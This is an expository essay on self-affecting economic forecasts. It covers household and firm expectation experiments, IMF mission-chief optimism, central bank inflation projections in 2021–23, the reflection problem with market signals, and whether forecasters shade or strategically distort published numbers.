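In the Bank of Italy's survey, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele found that firms led to expect higher inflation raised their prices somewhat and borrowed more, but also cut jobs and investment. When the ECB's policy rate had reached its floor, the firms raised prices more and no longer cut jobs, which is closer to what the model predicts. In New Zealand, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kumar (2018) gave managers information that lowered their inflation forecasts. The managers' firms then cut jobs and investment and hardly changed their prices.

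Households can respond to higher expected inflation by spending less, the opposite of what the model predicts. In *How Does Consumption Respond to News about Inflation?* (2023), Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues gave information about inflation to randomly chosen Dutch households. Those who came to expect higher inflation spent sharply less on durable goods such as cars and furniture, probably because they also became more pessimistic about their real incomes. The estimates for everyday spending were too imprecise to show whether it rose or fell.

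These experiments provide good evidence that expectations affect decisions, but the direction of the effect depends on what else people infer from higher inflation. This is a problem for Eggertsson and Woodford's proposal to promise a boom after a slump, which relies partly on people treating higher inflation as good news, because a household that hears only that prices will rise faster may put off buying a car.

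### Growth forecasts that undermine themselves

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth forecasts for all its member countries. Between 1990 and 2016 it overestimated the next year's growth by 0.58 percentage points on average, and it predicted only 258 of 1,094 recessions a year ahead. A recession makes earlier forecasts look too optimistic whatever caused it, so comparing forecast errors with later growth cannot on its own show whether the optimism did any harm.

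Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, avoided this problem by using changes in the IMF's mission chiefs. A mission chief leads the IMF's team for a country and strongly influences its growth forecast. Some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others, and the IMF regularly moves them between countries. If a chief had worked on Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, Beaudry and Willems used the chief's forecast errors for Albania and Thailand to predict how over-optimistic the forecast for Rwanda would be. They then tested whether Rwanda's economy did worse after the arrival of a chief who had been too optimistic elsewhere.

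Beaudry and Willems found that when the IMF overestimated a country's average growth by one percentage point, this lowered growth three years later by about one point. In the 2018 version of their paper, they estimated that it also raised the chance of a recession by about 8 percentage points, from an average of 25 percent. Fiscal crises became more likely too. They found no significant effect in advanced economies, where the IMF is one forecaster among many.

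After the IMF raised its growth forecast for a country, growth was higher for about two years and lower from the fourth year. Private borrowing rose first, and public debt grew faster from the second year. Investment fell as a share of output, so the extra borrowing seems to have paid mainly for consumption. An optimistic forecast can therefore be self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later. Older American studies also found that activity rose after the government announced a figure for output that it later revised down.

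The main weakness is that mission chiefs also advise governments, and a chief who expects strong growth may accept a looser budget. Beaudry and Willems assume that a chief's optimism affects the economy only through the forecast, but it could also do so through this advice. Their measure of optimism also predicts forecast errors less reliably in emerging and developing countries, where optimism should have the largest effects. The estimate of 8 points uses the one-year forecast error as an additional indicator of the team's optimism, but that error could reflect bad luck with lasting effects. An estimate based only on mission chiefs is larger, at 14 to 17 points, but less precise.

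Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a forecast can change output in a real economy, because it does not depend on comparing the forecast with its own outcome. Pessimism may not be as powerful. *The downside of great expectations* (2022), an article for the American Economic Association, reports that later work by Willems and Ramzy Al-Amine found only a small positive effect from excessive caution.

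### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In 2021 the Federal Reserve and the ECB projected that inflation would soon return to around 2 percent. The table compares their projections with actual inflation, in percent. The American figures compare the last quarter of each year with the same quarter a year earlier, and the European ones are annual averages.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed projection, June 2021 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
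| Fed projection, December 2021 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| **Actual, United States** | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| ECB projection, June 2021 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ECB projection, December 2021 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| **Actual, euro area** | 8.4 | 5.4 |

The Fed's policymakers also mispredicted their own interest rate decisions. In December 2021 their median projection for the policy rate at the end of 2022 was 0.9 percent, but the actual rate was more than 4 percent.

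One reading is that projections can do little against a large supply shock. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023) attributed most of the early rise in American inflation to energy and food prices and to shortages, which no announcement could have prevented. The projections did not hold down short-term expectations either. In late 2021, the Fed projected inflation below 3 percent for the following year, but American households in the University of Michigan's survey expected nearly 5 percent.

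The other reading is that inflation would have been worse if people had stopped believing in the target. In the earlier example, inflation equals cost pressures plus half of expected inflation. If a shock raises cost pressures from 1 to 4 and people still expect 2 percent inflation, inflation is 5 percent. A forecast of 8 percent would come true if everyone believed it, because 4 plus half of 8 is 8. A bank that publishes 2 percent and persuades everyone misses by 3 points, but inflation is 3 points lower than if it had published 8 percent and been believed.

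Long-run inflation expectations did stay stable. The Michigan survey's measure for the next five to ten years stayed close to 3 percent throughout, compared with almost 10 percent in early 1980. Professional forecasters in the euro area still expected about 2 percent in the long run. American inflation then fell quickly in 2023 without a recession, which would have been harder if workers and firms had come to expect years of high inflation.

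But this is better evidence for the value of stable expectations than of projections. People had lived with low inflation for decades, and from 2022 both banks raised interest rates sharply. Either could have kept long-run expectations steady even if the banks had published no projections. As the previous section showed, most households do not know what the central bank is saying. The first reading therefore seems right about the projections of 2021, while the second is probably right about the inflation targets and the banks' willingness to raise rates to meet them.

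### What real influence seems to require

A rough calculation helps to explain why projections have large effects in a laboratory and small effects elsewhere. In the previous section's example, a statement that reached one person in ten lowered average expected inflation by 0.1 points. If inflation falls by half a point for each one-point fall in average expected inflation, the statement lowers inflation by only 0.05 points. In the Berlin experiment, everyone saw the projection, and inflation moved almost one for one with the median expectation, or by more when the interest rate was zero.

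A forecast's effect depends more on how much its readers decide than on how many readers it has. A finance ministry in a developing country may base an entire budget on one growth forecast, which can then have a large effect even if no household has heard of it. The same forecast has less effect in a country where banks, research institutes and rating agencies all publish their own.

The experiments also suggest that forecasts work better when they cover what people need to predict and would still be right if everyone adopted them. Changing beliefs does not guarantee the expected outcome, since Dutch households that expected more inflation bought less, and countries that expected more growth ended up with more debt and less growth. There is fairly good evidence that ordinary quarterly inflation projections in rich countries influence professional forecasters, but little evidence that inflation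 would have been noticeably different without the projections.

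## What happens when policymakers rely on forecasts they have shaped?

Central banks study the expectations of professional forecasters and bond traders to find out where the economy is going, but they also influence those expectations. The expectations may therefore repeat the bank's own view instead of providing an independent one.

In *Panel Discussion*, Paul Samuelson (1994) compared Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, to a monkey that sees a mirror for the first time and thinks its reflection is giving it new information. Greenspan spoke of acting in accord with the bond market, but Samuelson thought that bond prices mostly reflected what traders had already heard Greenspan say. Traders had few independent views about inflation and a lot to lose overnight if they misjudged the Fed. They used to sell bonds when weekly figures showed the money supply growing fast. Samuelson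 thought they did this because they expected the Fed to believe that money growth caused inflation, whether or not they believed it themselves.

A policymaker learns less from forecasts or prices that mostly reflect its own expected actions. Morris and Shin (2018) call this the reflection problem in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*.

### Why a bank cannot simply target private forecasts

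In the 1990s several economists proposed using private forecasts to guide central banks. Hall and Mankiw suggested using the consensus forecast of nominal income (total income in current prices) to hold a central bank to its announced target, and Scott Sumner suggested using the price of a futures contract. Forecasters and traders have good reasons to be accurate, and anyone could check whether the bank was keeping their forecasts on target. In the forecast targeting described earlier, the bank instead uses its own forecast.

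Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that strictly targeting inflation forecasts usually cannot work. Suppose the target is 2 percent, and forecasters notice a rise in costs that will push inflation to 4 percent unless the bank acts. The bank can learn of the rise only from their forecasts. If they forecast 4 percent, the bank tightens policy, inflation is 2 percent and the forecast is wrong. If they allow for this response and forecast 2 percent, the bank sees no reason to act and inflation is 4 percent. If the bank offset every such threat, the correct forecast would always be 2 percent, so the bank could not learn of any threat from the forecasts. A rational expectations equilibrium therefore exists only if the bank can observe the threat some other way, in which case it doesn't need the forecasts.

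A less complete response avoids the contradiction but doesn't settle how strongly the bank should respond. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, had already shown this with a simple example. Let s be the pressure on inflation, in points above the target, and f the forecast, measured the same way. The bank lowers inflation by k points for each point of f. Apart from surprises nobody could foresee, inflation ends up s − k × f points above the target, so the correct forecast is

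f = s/(1 + k)

A correct forecast exists for any k, but the bank always wants a different k from the one forecasters have allowed for. The table assumes a pressure of 2 points.

| Bank's response k | Correct forecast, points above target | Inflation, points above target | Response the bank would now prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
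| 99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100 |

When k is 1, forecasts show only half of the pressure, so a bank that understands this will want to respond twice as strongly. Once forecasters allow for that, their forecasts show only a third of the pressure. The bank could stop at some very large k and keep inflation close to the target, but Woodford objects that this would give the forecaster extreme power over the economy. If k were 99, a forecast 0.1 points too high would lower inflation by 9.9 points.

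Bernanke and Woodford also found that policies close to strict targeting are likely to have undesirable properties, and that looser rules based on forecasts are especially prone to indeterminacy, meaning that several paths for inflation could come true. In another of Woodford's examples, a central bank creates more money whenever short-term interest rates rise above longer-term ones, because this gap usually means that people want to hold more money. If people expect a temporary burst of inflation for no good reason, short-term rates rise and people expect them to fall back, which produces the same gap. The bank then creates money, and prices rise as people expected. With Woodford's illustrative numbers, the bank can offset up to about 40 percent of the price swings caused by changes in the demand for money. If it responds more strongly, self-fulfilling inflation becomes possible.

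### Asking forecasters about causes

Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank ultimately has to rely on its own structural model of what causes inflation and how policy affects it. According to Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, they also suggested that the bank could put private forecasters' estimates of the shocks hitting the economy into this model. In the example above, forecasters would report that higher costs will add 2 points to inflation. The bank could then offset the full 2 points without making the report wrong, because its policy does not change how much costs have risen.

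Woolsey objects that the argument assumes forecasters all have the true model. If they did, he says, the bank should hire one of them. Since nobody has it, he thinks the bank should give some weight to private forecasts that disagree with its own. His warning against trusting the bank's model too much is fair, but the circularity doesn't depend on forecasters agreeing. Forecasters with different models still have to allow for what they expect the bank to do.

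Sumner discussed this "circularity problem" in an exchange published by Cato Unbound (2009). Supporters of futures-based policy have proposed a version in which trading in the contracts adjusts the money supply directly, so officials would not have to infer what traders know from the price.

### How much weight should market signals get?

Bernanke and Woodford's bank depends entirely on private forecasts. Morris and Shin's 2018 model gives the bank some evidence of its own, such as unpublished surveys, and asks how it should combine this with what it sees in markets. Everyone is trying to judge the state of the economy, θ. Each market participant has some private information about θ, and all of them see a public signal, which Morris and Shin interpret as the conventional wisdom. The precision of a piece of information is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so more precise information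 has smaller errors. The symbols are:

- α, β and γ: the precision of the public signal, of each participant's private information, and of the bank's own evidence
- λ (lambda): the weight the bank puts on the average action of market participants, with 1 − λ on its own evidence
- w: how much participants care about matching the bank's action, with 1 − w for matching θ itself
- ξ (xi): the weight participants put on their private information, with 1 − ξ on the public signal

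A participant chooses w times the action expected from the bank, plus 1 − w times the expected θ. Since the bank partly copies the market, this is the same as

wλ × expected average action + (1 − wλ) × expected θ

The public signal is a better guide to the average action than to θ, because everyone else has seen it too. The larger wλ is, the more weight participants therefore put on it. When all of them do this consistently,

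ξ = β(1 − wλ) / (α + β(1 − wλ))

If the bank ignores the market, λ is zero and ξ is β/(α + β), the best weight for someone who only wants to estimate θ. A higher λ has the same effect on ξ as less precise private information. Morris and Shin work out the case where w, α and γ are all 1 and β is 2. The weights of 0.63 and 0.71 in the table are theirs, and the remaining figures follow from their formulas.

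| Bank's weight on the market (λ) | Participants' weight on private information (ξ) | Bank's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.63 (best choice if the bank can commit) | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 (outcome if it cannot) | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

A bank that relied on the market alone would do as badly here as one that ignored it, because participants would repeat the conventional wisdom. A naive bank might give the market a weight of 0.9, which would be best if participants kept giving their private information a weight of 0.67. But once they adjusted, the bank's error would be about twice what it could have been.

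The bank also has a commitment problem, as it does when it promises a boom. Once participants have acted, the bank is tempted to rely on their actions a little more, because doing so can no longer make those actions less informative. Participants foresee this and put less weight on their own information. The bank does better if it can bind itself to a rule that puts less weight on the market. The gain from doing so is small in this example, and far smaller than the gain from using market information at all.

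These results depend on the bank being unable to correct for the conventional wisdom. Suppose participants give equal weight to their private information and to the public signal. If the public signal is 4 and the average action is 3, the private information must average 2, and a bank that knew the weights, the signal and the average action could work out θ exactly. Morris and Shin acknowledge that such a bank could make its error almost zero. They don't consider this case relevant to policy, partly because they argue that conventional wisdom changes too quickly for a policy rule to include it.

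A central bank can also weaken market signals by publishing what it thinks. *Central Bank Transparency and the Signal Value of Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2005) models a bank that learns about the economy by watching what people do. If the bank publishes its estimates, people rely on them, and their behaviour reveals less of what they know. With the paper's values for people's behaviour, and a variance of 0.1 for the bank's observation error, publication raises the bank's average squared error by about 80 percent.

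### Regulators who watch share prices

Bank regulators face a similar problem when they use share prices to decide which banks need help. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses a regulator who knows less than investors do. Suppose that intervention adds 20 to the value of a bank's shares, and that the regulator thinks it worth the cost only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than 60. Investors who expect this will pay 70 both for shares in a weak bank that would be worth 50 without help and for shares in a sound bank worth 70.

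A regulator who knows only that the price is 70 can't tell whether the bank is weak or sound. If the regulator does nothing at that price, the weak bank's shares are worth 50, and a price of 50 would prompt a rescue. If the regulator intervenes, the sound bank's shares are worth 90. So no set of prices is consistent with the regulator's response to them, just as no forecast was right for the troubled bank in the first section. Bond and colleagues suggest that trading would break down in practice, because dealers would lose money at any price they offered.

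The regulator's own information can be less precise than the investors'. It only has to distinguish a bank worth 50 from one worth 70, so an estimate that is never wrong by as much as 10 is good enough. The share price narrows the possibilities to two, and the regulator uses its estimate to choose between them. Market prices are therefore more useful to a regulator who also examines banks directly, but they can't replace those examinations. If the regulator's errors can be almost as large as 10, another equilibrium is possible in which a regulator who watches share prices intervenes too often. One who watches the price of bank debt may intervene too rarely, and watching both prices removes this problem.

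Bond and colleagues also propose a prediction market in a contract that pays 1 if the regulator intervenes and nothing otherwise. If the shares cost 70 and the contract costs 1, the bank is weak; if the contract costs nothing, the bank is sound. In their model this works however poor the regulator's own information is, but outsiders must be able to verify whether the regulator intervened. They note that futures on the Fed's policy rate already serve this purpose for monetary policy. The regulator does not need this market when intervention lowers the value of the shares, as a forced sale of assets to protect depositors might, because a weak bank's shares then cost less than a sound bank's whether or not investors expect the regulator to act.

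Bond and colleagues assume that prices start out reflecting everything investors know. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) studied whether traders would still put their knowledge into prices if governments acted on them. Suppose a bank's shares trade at 70, and a trader who discovers they are worth 50 bets on a fall. If the bet lowers the price enough to prompt a rescue worth 20 per share, the trader gains nothing. Traders who expect the government to act on prices may therefore trade less on what they know. The published version, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (2015), also treats the information in prices as dependent on how governments use it.

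### How large is the problem in practice?

Traders pay close attention to whatever they think the central bank is watching. In October 1979 the Fed began to emphasise growth in the money stock. Morris and Shin's 2005 paper cites Vance Roley's comparison of movements in the three-month Treasury bill yield in the hour and a half around each weekly money announcement. Their variance was more than 30 times larger in the three years after the change than in the two years before it. Interest rates were generally more volatile in those years, which may explain part of the increase.

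The same paper discusses two American employment surveys that George Perry found about equally good at tracking the labour market. Traders react much more to the one the Fed is known to prefer. This shows that traders try to anticipate the Fed, as Samuelson said, but it doesn't show that the Fed learns less from prices as a result. Morris and Shin describe their own argument as conjectural, because the loss of information is hard to measure.

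Their 2018 paper has a more recent example. In an inflation swap, one party, such as a pension fund, pays a fixed rate each year and receives actual inflation in return, so central banks can use the fixed rate as a measure of expected inflation. Especially after 2014, this rate began to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields. If traders know that a low swap rate will lead to easier policy, they have a reason to buy bonds as soon as it falls, and yields fall before the central bank acts. But low bond yields may also make the swap's fixed payments more attractive to investors, who then accept a lower rate, so the swap rate can fall even though nobody expects less inflation. A real fall in expected inflation would also lower both the swap rate and bond yields, so the fact that they move together doesn't show which explanation is right.

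Evidence from bank supervision is more direct. Bond and colleagues cite Robert DeYoung and colleagues (2001), who found that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after unexpectedly poor examination results, as one would expect if investors thought the regulator would now step in. Other studies they cite found that debt prices were only weakly related to risk when government support was more likely.

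It is harder to tell why an indicator failed. Morris and Shin connect the reflection problem with Goodhart's law, which they state as the rule that a useful statistical measure stops being useful once policymakers target it. Fuhrer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, quotes Greenspan's 1993 report to Congress that the historical relationships between money, income and prices had "largely broken down". By then the Fed had downgraded M2, a broad measure of money, as a guide to policy. The breakdown fits Goodhart's law, but financial changes unrelated to the Fed's use of M2 could also have caused it.

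Another reason for caution, from Woodford's 1994 paper, is that an indicator can lose its forecasting record because the bank is using it well. Suppose an indicator signals that inflation will rise by 2 points, and the bank offsets the threat completely. Inflation stays on target, and the indicator appears to predict nothing. A statistician might then advise the bank to ignore it, but if the bank did, inflation would rise by 2 points the next time the threat appeared.

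Market prices also seem to contain information that policymakers lack. Bond and colleagues cite several studies that found such information in the prices of bank shares and debt, and American supervisors make substantial use of those prices. Traders do not always repeat what the central bank says. In 2011 they rejected the Riksbank's projected path for interest rates, and they were right.

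## What should a forecaster report when others act on the forecast?

A central bank's staff know that its policymakers will act on their inflation forecast and so change inflation. Suppose inflation will be 3 points above target if the policy rate doesn't change, and the policymakers lower inflation by half a point for each point the forecast is above target. The staff could report 3, which is what would happen if the rate didn't change. They could report 2, which will come true because the policymakers will respond by lowering inflation by 1 point. Or they could report zero, if they think firms will raise prices less when they expect low inflation.

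Readers who mix up these reports will misjudge the forecaster. Suppose the staff forecast inflation 3 points above target, and policymakers respond by lowering it 1.5 points. Inflation ends up 1.5 points above target, so the forecast looks 1.5 points too high, although it was exactly right about inflation under unchanged policy.

### Forecasts that assume a policy

A conditional forecast, like the 3, assumes a given policy. An unconditional forecast, like the 2, allows for how policy will respond, so the forecaster also has to predict the policy rate.

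The simplest assumption is that the policy rate will not change. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, points out that this is least realistic when the economy is in trouble, which is when people most need a good forecast. The ECB and the Bank of England use the path that financial markets expect, so they don't have to reveal their own plans, but markets are often wrong. In 2010 and 2011 they expected the Bank of England to raise its rate, and it didn't. More recently they kept expecting looser policy than the Bank set. The central banks of Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden let the assumed rate respond to the economic outlook, which makes their forecasts more or less unconditional.

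Binder and Sekkel explain in *Central Bank Forecasting* (2023) that the Fed's policymakers each assume in their projections the policy they personally think appropriate. An official who expects colleagues to set rates too low can therefore still project inflation on target.

Forecasters can find it hard to stick to an assumption they don't believe. *Forecasts and Inflation Reports* (Faust and Leeper, 2005) discusses forecasts that the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank used to publish, which assumed that the policy interest rate would stay constant. These mostly showed inflation returning to target on schedule, which implied that the rate did not need to change. Yet both banks changed their rates regularly, and markets could predict many of the changes. Faust and Leeper suspect that when experts adjust a conditional forecast by judgement, they drift towards what they expect to happen.

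### Which kind tells the public more?

Faust and Leeper compare the central bank to a bus driver whose passenger asks when they will arrive. The driver could answer that the trip usually takes 48 hours. Instead she says that it takes 48 hours at 60 miles an hour, with almost no risk of a collision, and 40 hours at 80 miles an hour, allowing for a one percent chance of a collision. Both of these forecasts may be correct, but the passenger still doesn't know how fast the driver will go.

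In their simplest model, the two kinds of forecast differ by

conditional − unconditional = effect of the policy rate × (assumed rate − expected rate)

Suppose each extra percentage point on the policy rate lowers inflation by half a point, and the bank forecasts 3 percent inflation if its rate stays at 4 percent. If it privately expects to raise the rate to 5 percent, it expects 2.5 percent inflation, and if it expects to raise the rate to 6 percent, it expects 2 percent. The published forecast is the same in both cases, so readers can't work out what inflation the bank expects unless they already know what rate it expects to set. A forecast based on the interest rates markets expect is close to unconditional only if the bank expects similar rates, and then the forecast gives markets little new information about interest rates.

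A second conditional forecast shows only how strongly the bank thinks its rate affects inflation, and in practice it may not show even that. The Bank of England published pairs of forecasts, one assuming a constant rate and the other assuming the market path. Faust and Leeper calculated the effect of the policy rate implied by each pair and found that it varied wildly and often had the wrong sign.

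Faust and Leeper conclude that a central bank should first publish an unconditional forecast of its policy rate, then unconditional forecasts of inflation and output, and only then conditional ones. One objection is that people will treat the rate forecast as a promise, as many Australians did in 2021. Faust and Leeper answer that explaining why rates turned out differently is part of being open, though they leave it to others to judge the political risks. Their argument about what conditional forecasts leave out seems right. But the benefit of publishing rate forecasts may be small, because Jain and Sutherland found that private forecasters did not agree more or make smaller errors when banks published them.

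Policymakers, by contrast, choose the policy rate, so they need to know what would happen at each rate they might set.

### Why a forecaster who wants only accuracy may shade the number

In the opening example the staff knew how strongly the policymakers would respond. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, study a forecaster who doesn't know this and who wants only to minimise the average squared error. In a simplified case, inflation in points above target is

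inflation = 3 − x × forecast

where x is the strength of the response. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0, so that the policymakers ignore the forecast, or 1, so that they take off a full point for each point of it. Then x has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The table leaves out other surprises, which would add the same amount to every error.

| Forecast | Inflation if x = 0 | Inflation if x = 1 | Average inflation | Average squared error |
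|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.50 |

Only a forecast of 2 matches the average outcome it produces, so it is the unbiased one. But a forecast of 1.8 has a smaller squared error, even though inflation then averages 2.1. To see why, write f for the forecast and split the error into two parts:

average squared error = (3 − 1.5f)² + 0.25f²

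The first part is the squared bias, which is zero at f = 2. The second is the variance of inflation, which grows with the forecast because whether policymakers respond or ignore it makes a bigger difference to inflation when the forecast is higher. Lowering the forecast from 2 to 1.8 adds 0.09 to the squared bias and removes 0.19 from the variance. The sum is 9 − 9f + 2.5f², which is smallest at f = 1.8.

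The bias arises only when policymakers act on the forecast and the forecaster doesn't know x. A forecaster who knew x could allow for it exactly. If policymakers acted on something other than the forecast, not knowing x would make the errors larger, but the best forecast would still be the average outcome.

The policymakers in this example take the forecast at face value. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu also consider policymakers who know that the forecast is biased and can work out the true pressure on inflation. The forecaster still reports a biased number. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The policymakers then respond to the full 3 points of pressure, and inflation averages 1.5 points above target, but the forecaster reports 0.9 points. Reporting 1.5 would be worse for the forecaster, because the policymakers would infer 5 points of pressure and might respond far too strongly.

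In this model forecasts are biased towards the target, so they are too low when the pressure on inflation is above target and too high when it is below. The bias is large in these examples because the response is so uncertain. If x typically differed from its average by only 0.1, the formula implies a bias of about 1 percent of the gap between the pressure and the target, or 0.03 points when the gap is 3.

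Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu drew their evidence from the Fed staff's inflation forecasts four quarters ahead, using ten-year windows ending between 1980 and 2019. The forecasts were too high for long periods and too low for others. They also estimated how much higher inflation turned out for each extra point in the forecast. By the usual standard, this slope should be one. It was close to one from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s and again at the end of the 1990s. It fell below zero by the mid-2000s and was indistinguishable from zero in the last part of the sample.

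The model can produce both patterns. The bias changes sign when the pressure on inflation moves from one side of the target to the other. The slope falls to zero if policymakers begin to offset the pressure fully on average, because inflation then averages the target whatever the forecast is.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim that this is the only explanation or a complete one. The staff start from an assumed path for the policy rate, so their forecasts may be partly conditional, and the model applies only to unconditional ones. A slope near zero can also arise without shading, because a good forecast, like Woodford's indicator in the previous section, can seem useless if the central bank offsets every threat it reveals. And since the bias is small under modest uncertainty, shading probably doesn't explain much of the staff's errors. The paper is more convincing as a warning that a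 biased forecast doesn't prove the forecaster was careless or had an aim other than accuracy.

The forecaster in this model can report only one forecast of the final outcome. Like the reports on causes in the previous section, a conditional forecast of 3 would avoid the problem, as long as nobody scored it against actual inflation.

### When the forecaster wants people to believe something

A central bank cares about inflation and output as well as accuracy. Jensen (2024), in *Optimal forward guidance in monetary policy*, asks what it would publish if people fully believed its projections. Suppose the target is 2 percent and higher costs are about to add 2 points to inflation. The bank projects zero inflation for next year. Firms believe this and hold back their price rises, which roughly cancels the effect of the higher costs, so inflation stays at 2 percent this year with no loss of output.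 Next year the bank aims for 2 percent again, as it always intended, and its projection turns out to be about 2 points too low.

No honest projection works as well. The best honest projection describes a plan that the bank will later want to abandon, which is the problem of time inconsistency described earlier. An honest projection of a plan that the bank will want to keep to helps if the public forecasts less precisely than the bank, but changes nothing if the public already forecasts as well. Such a projection can also do harm, for instance by revealing that the bank is less determined to fight inflation than people thought.

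A bank that misled people by 2 points would soon lose its influence over them. Jensen argues that smaller distortions could escape notice, because honest forecasts also miss by a lot, and that a bank breaking an announced rule would be easier to catch. But small distortions achieve little, because a projection that lowers expected inflation by 0.15 points lowers actual inflation by about the same amount at most.

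Jensen then compared the Fed policymakers' projections from 2008 to 2019 with surveys of professional forecasters. The policymakers projected lower inflation in 96 of the 123 cases where the two differed, and the average gap was 0.15 percentage points. They projected about 0.2 points more growth than the forecasters from 2008 to 2015, and 0.13 points less from 2016 to 2019. Jensen notes that a recovering economy would have benefited if people had expected more growth. It would also have benefited if they had expected less inflation, because they would have worried less about an early rise in interest rates. Jensen argues that the Fed had a reason to mislead people, but does not claim that it did.

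Chance alone probably doesn't explain such a consistent gap in the inflation projections, though Jensen's test exaggerates how unlikely that explanation is. The test treats the projections as independent coin tosses, but someone who expects low inflation in March will probably still expect it in June.

There are several innocent explanations. The policymakers may simply have been influenced by their staff, who forecast even lower inflation than they did in 105 of 107 cases and were also more optimistic about growth than private forecasters from 2008 to 2015. The staff can't have written their forecasts to sway the public, because those forecasts stay confidential for about five years. The policymakers' projections also assume the policy each of them preferred, while private forecasters had to predict what the Fed would do. Private forecasters also disagreed among themselves. Between 2008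 and 2014, those outside finance predicted 0.28 points more inflation on average than those inside it, a difference about as large as the Fed's own gap in its widest years.

The direction of the gap also counts against the strategic reading. The policy rate was near zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, when Eggertsson and Woodford would want people to expect more inflation. If the Fed had been following their advice and willing to mislead, it would have projected too much inflation. The evidence therefore shows that policymakers and private forecasters saw the economy differently, and gives little reason to suspect deception.

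The policymakers may also have tried to influence each other. Binder and Sekkel cite Peter Tillmann's finding that nonvoting members of the Fed's committee who wanted higher interest rates forecast more inflation than the consensus. Without a vote, they had few other ways to affect the decision. But people who sincerely expect high inflation also tend to want higher rates. Binder and Sekkel also mention Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent's suggestion that the committee's forecasts describe a worst case, which it uses to choose policies that would still work if the staff's model were wrong. Such forecasts could serve that purpose even if they were regularly wrong.

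### What a track record can reveal

Central bank forecasts have often erred in the same direction for years at a time. Binder and Sekkel report in their survey that early tests found no significant bias in the Fed staff's inflation forecasts, partly because the staff predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and too much in the 1980s, and the errors cancelled out. ECB staff predicted too little inflation before the financial crisis and too much after 2013. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) finds that the Bank repeatedly underpredicted inflation and wage growth after 2022 and had overpredicted unemployment since 2015.

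The ECB's inflation forecasts and the Bank of England's recent ones have tended to err towards the target, as Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model predicts. But forecasters who were overconfident in their bank's ability to hit the target would make the same errors, and so would a bank that wanted the public to share that confidence. Caution can also cause bias. Carlos Capistrán found that since the early 1980s the Fed's forecasts have looked like those of someone who minds inflation above target more than inflation below it. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show that a bias exists, but not which of these causes produced it.

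Comparisons with other forecasters are useful because everyone faces the same surprises. The Bank of England's typical error for inflation a year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015 to 2019 and 3.7 points in 2022 to 2025. Outside forecasters missed by about as much over the decade as a whole, so the increase does not by itself show that the Bank became less skilled. Coroneo finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters and better than simple statistical benchmarks. Christina and David Romer found that the average squared error of the Fed staff's inflation forecasts was about 25 percent smaller than that of commercial forecasts, but this lead later shrank or disappeared.

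Even a lead in accuracy is hard to interpret when one forecaster has influence. A central bank's staff may predict inflation better because they know more about what the bank will do, rather than because they understand the economy better. Influence can also make a forecaster less accurate. In the example with the table, the forecaster who reports 1.8 has an average squared error of 0.90. A rival whom the policymakers ignore can see that forecast, publish the average outcome of 2.1 and get an error of 0.81. The rival understands the economy no better, but can report the average outcome without changing it.

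A track record is more informative if the forecaster also records what policy the forecast assumed. Faust and Leeper allowed for the gap between assumed and actual interest rates, and still found that errors in the Bank of England's and the Riksbank's growth forecasts were partly predictable from the forecasts themselves. The evidence against the inflation forecasts was weaker. British inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. The Bank used its models to work out what it would have forecast if it had known what was coming. Later rises in energy prices accounted for about half of the miss, and other global factors for most of the rest. The Bank had also raised its interest rate further than the forecasts assumed, which made the miss smaller. Neither energy prices nor interest rates could fully explain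 why inflation then stayed high for so long, so the Bank concluded that it needed a better model of how wages and prices affect each other.

This kind of analysis can find mistakes in a forecaster's model of the economy, but it can't show whether the forecaster believed the published number. Jensen's ideal test would compare policymakers' official projections with their private expectations, which they do not disclose.

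## Should central banks publish less?

Jensen's test would require policymakers to disclose more, but the Federal Reserve has begun to disclose less. In June 2026, at Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chair, the Fed removed forward guidance from its policy statement. Eighteen of the 19 policymakers submitted projections, but Warsh did not (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). He also set up a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot.

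### The case for publishing

Traders who misjudge the central bank's plans can set long-term interest rates at levels it does not want. If they wrongly expect a rate cut next year, two-year loans will be cheaper than the central bank intended, and people will borrow more. Publishing the plan can prevent this, as long as traders believe it.

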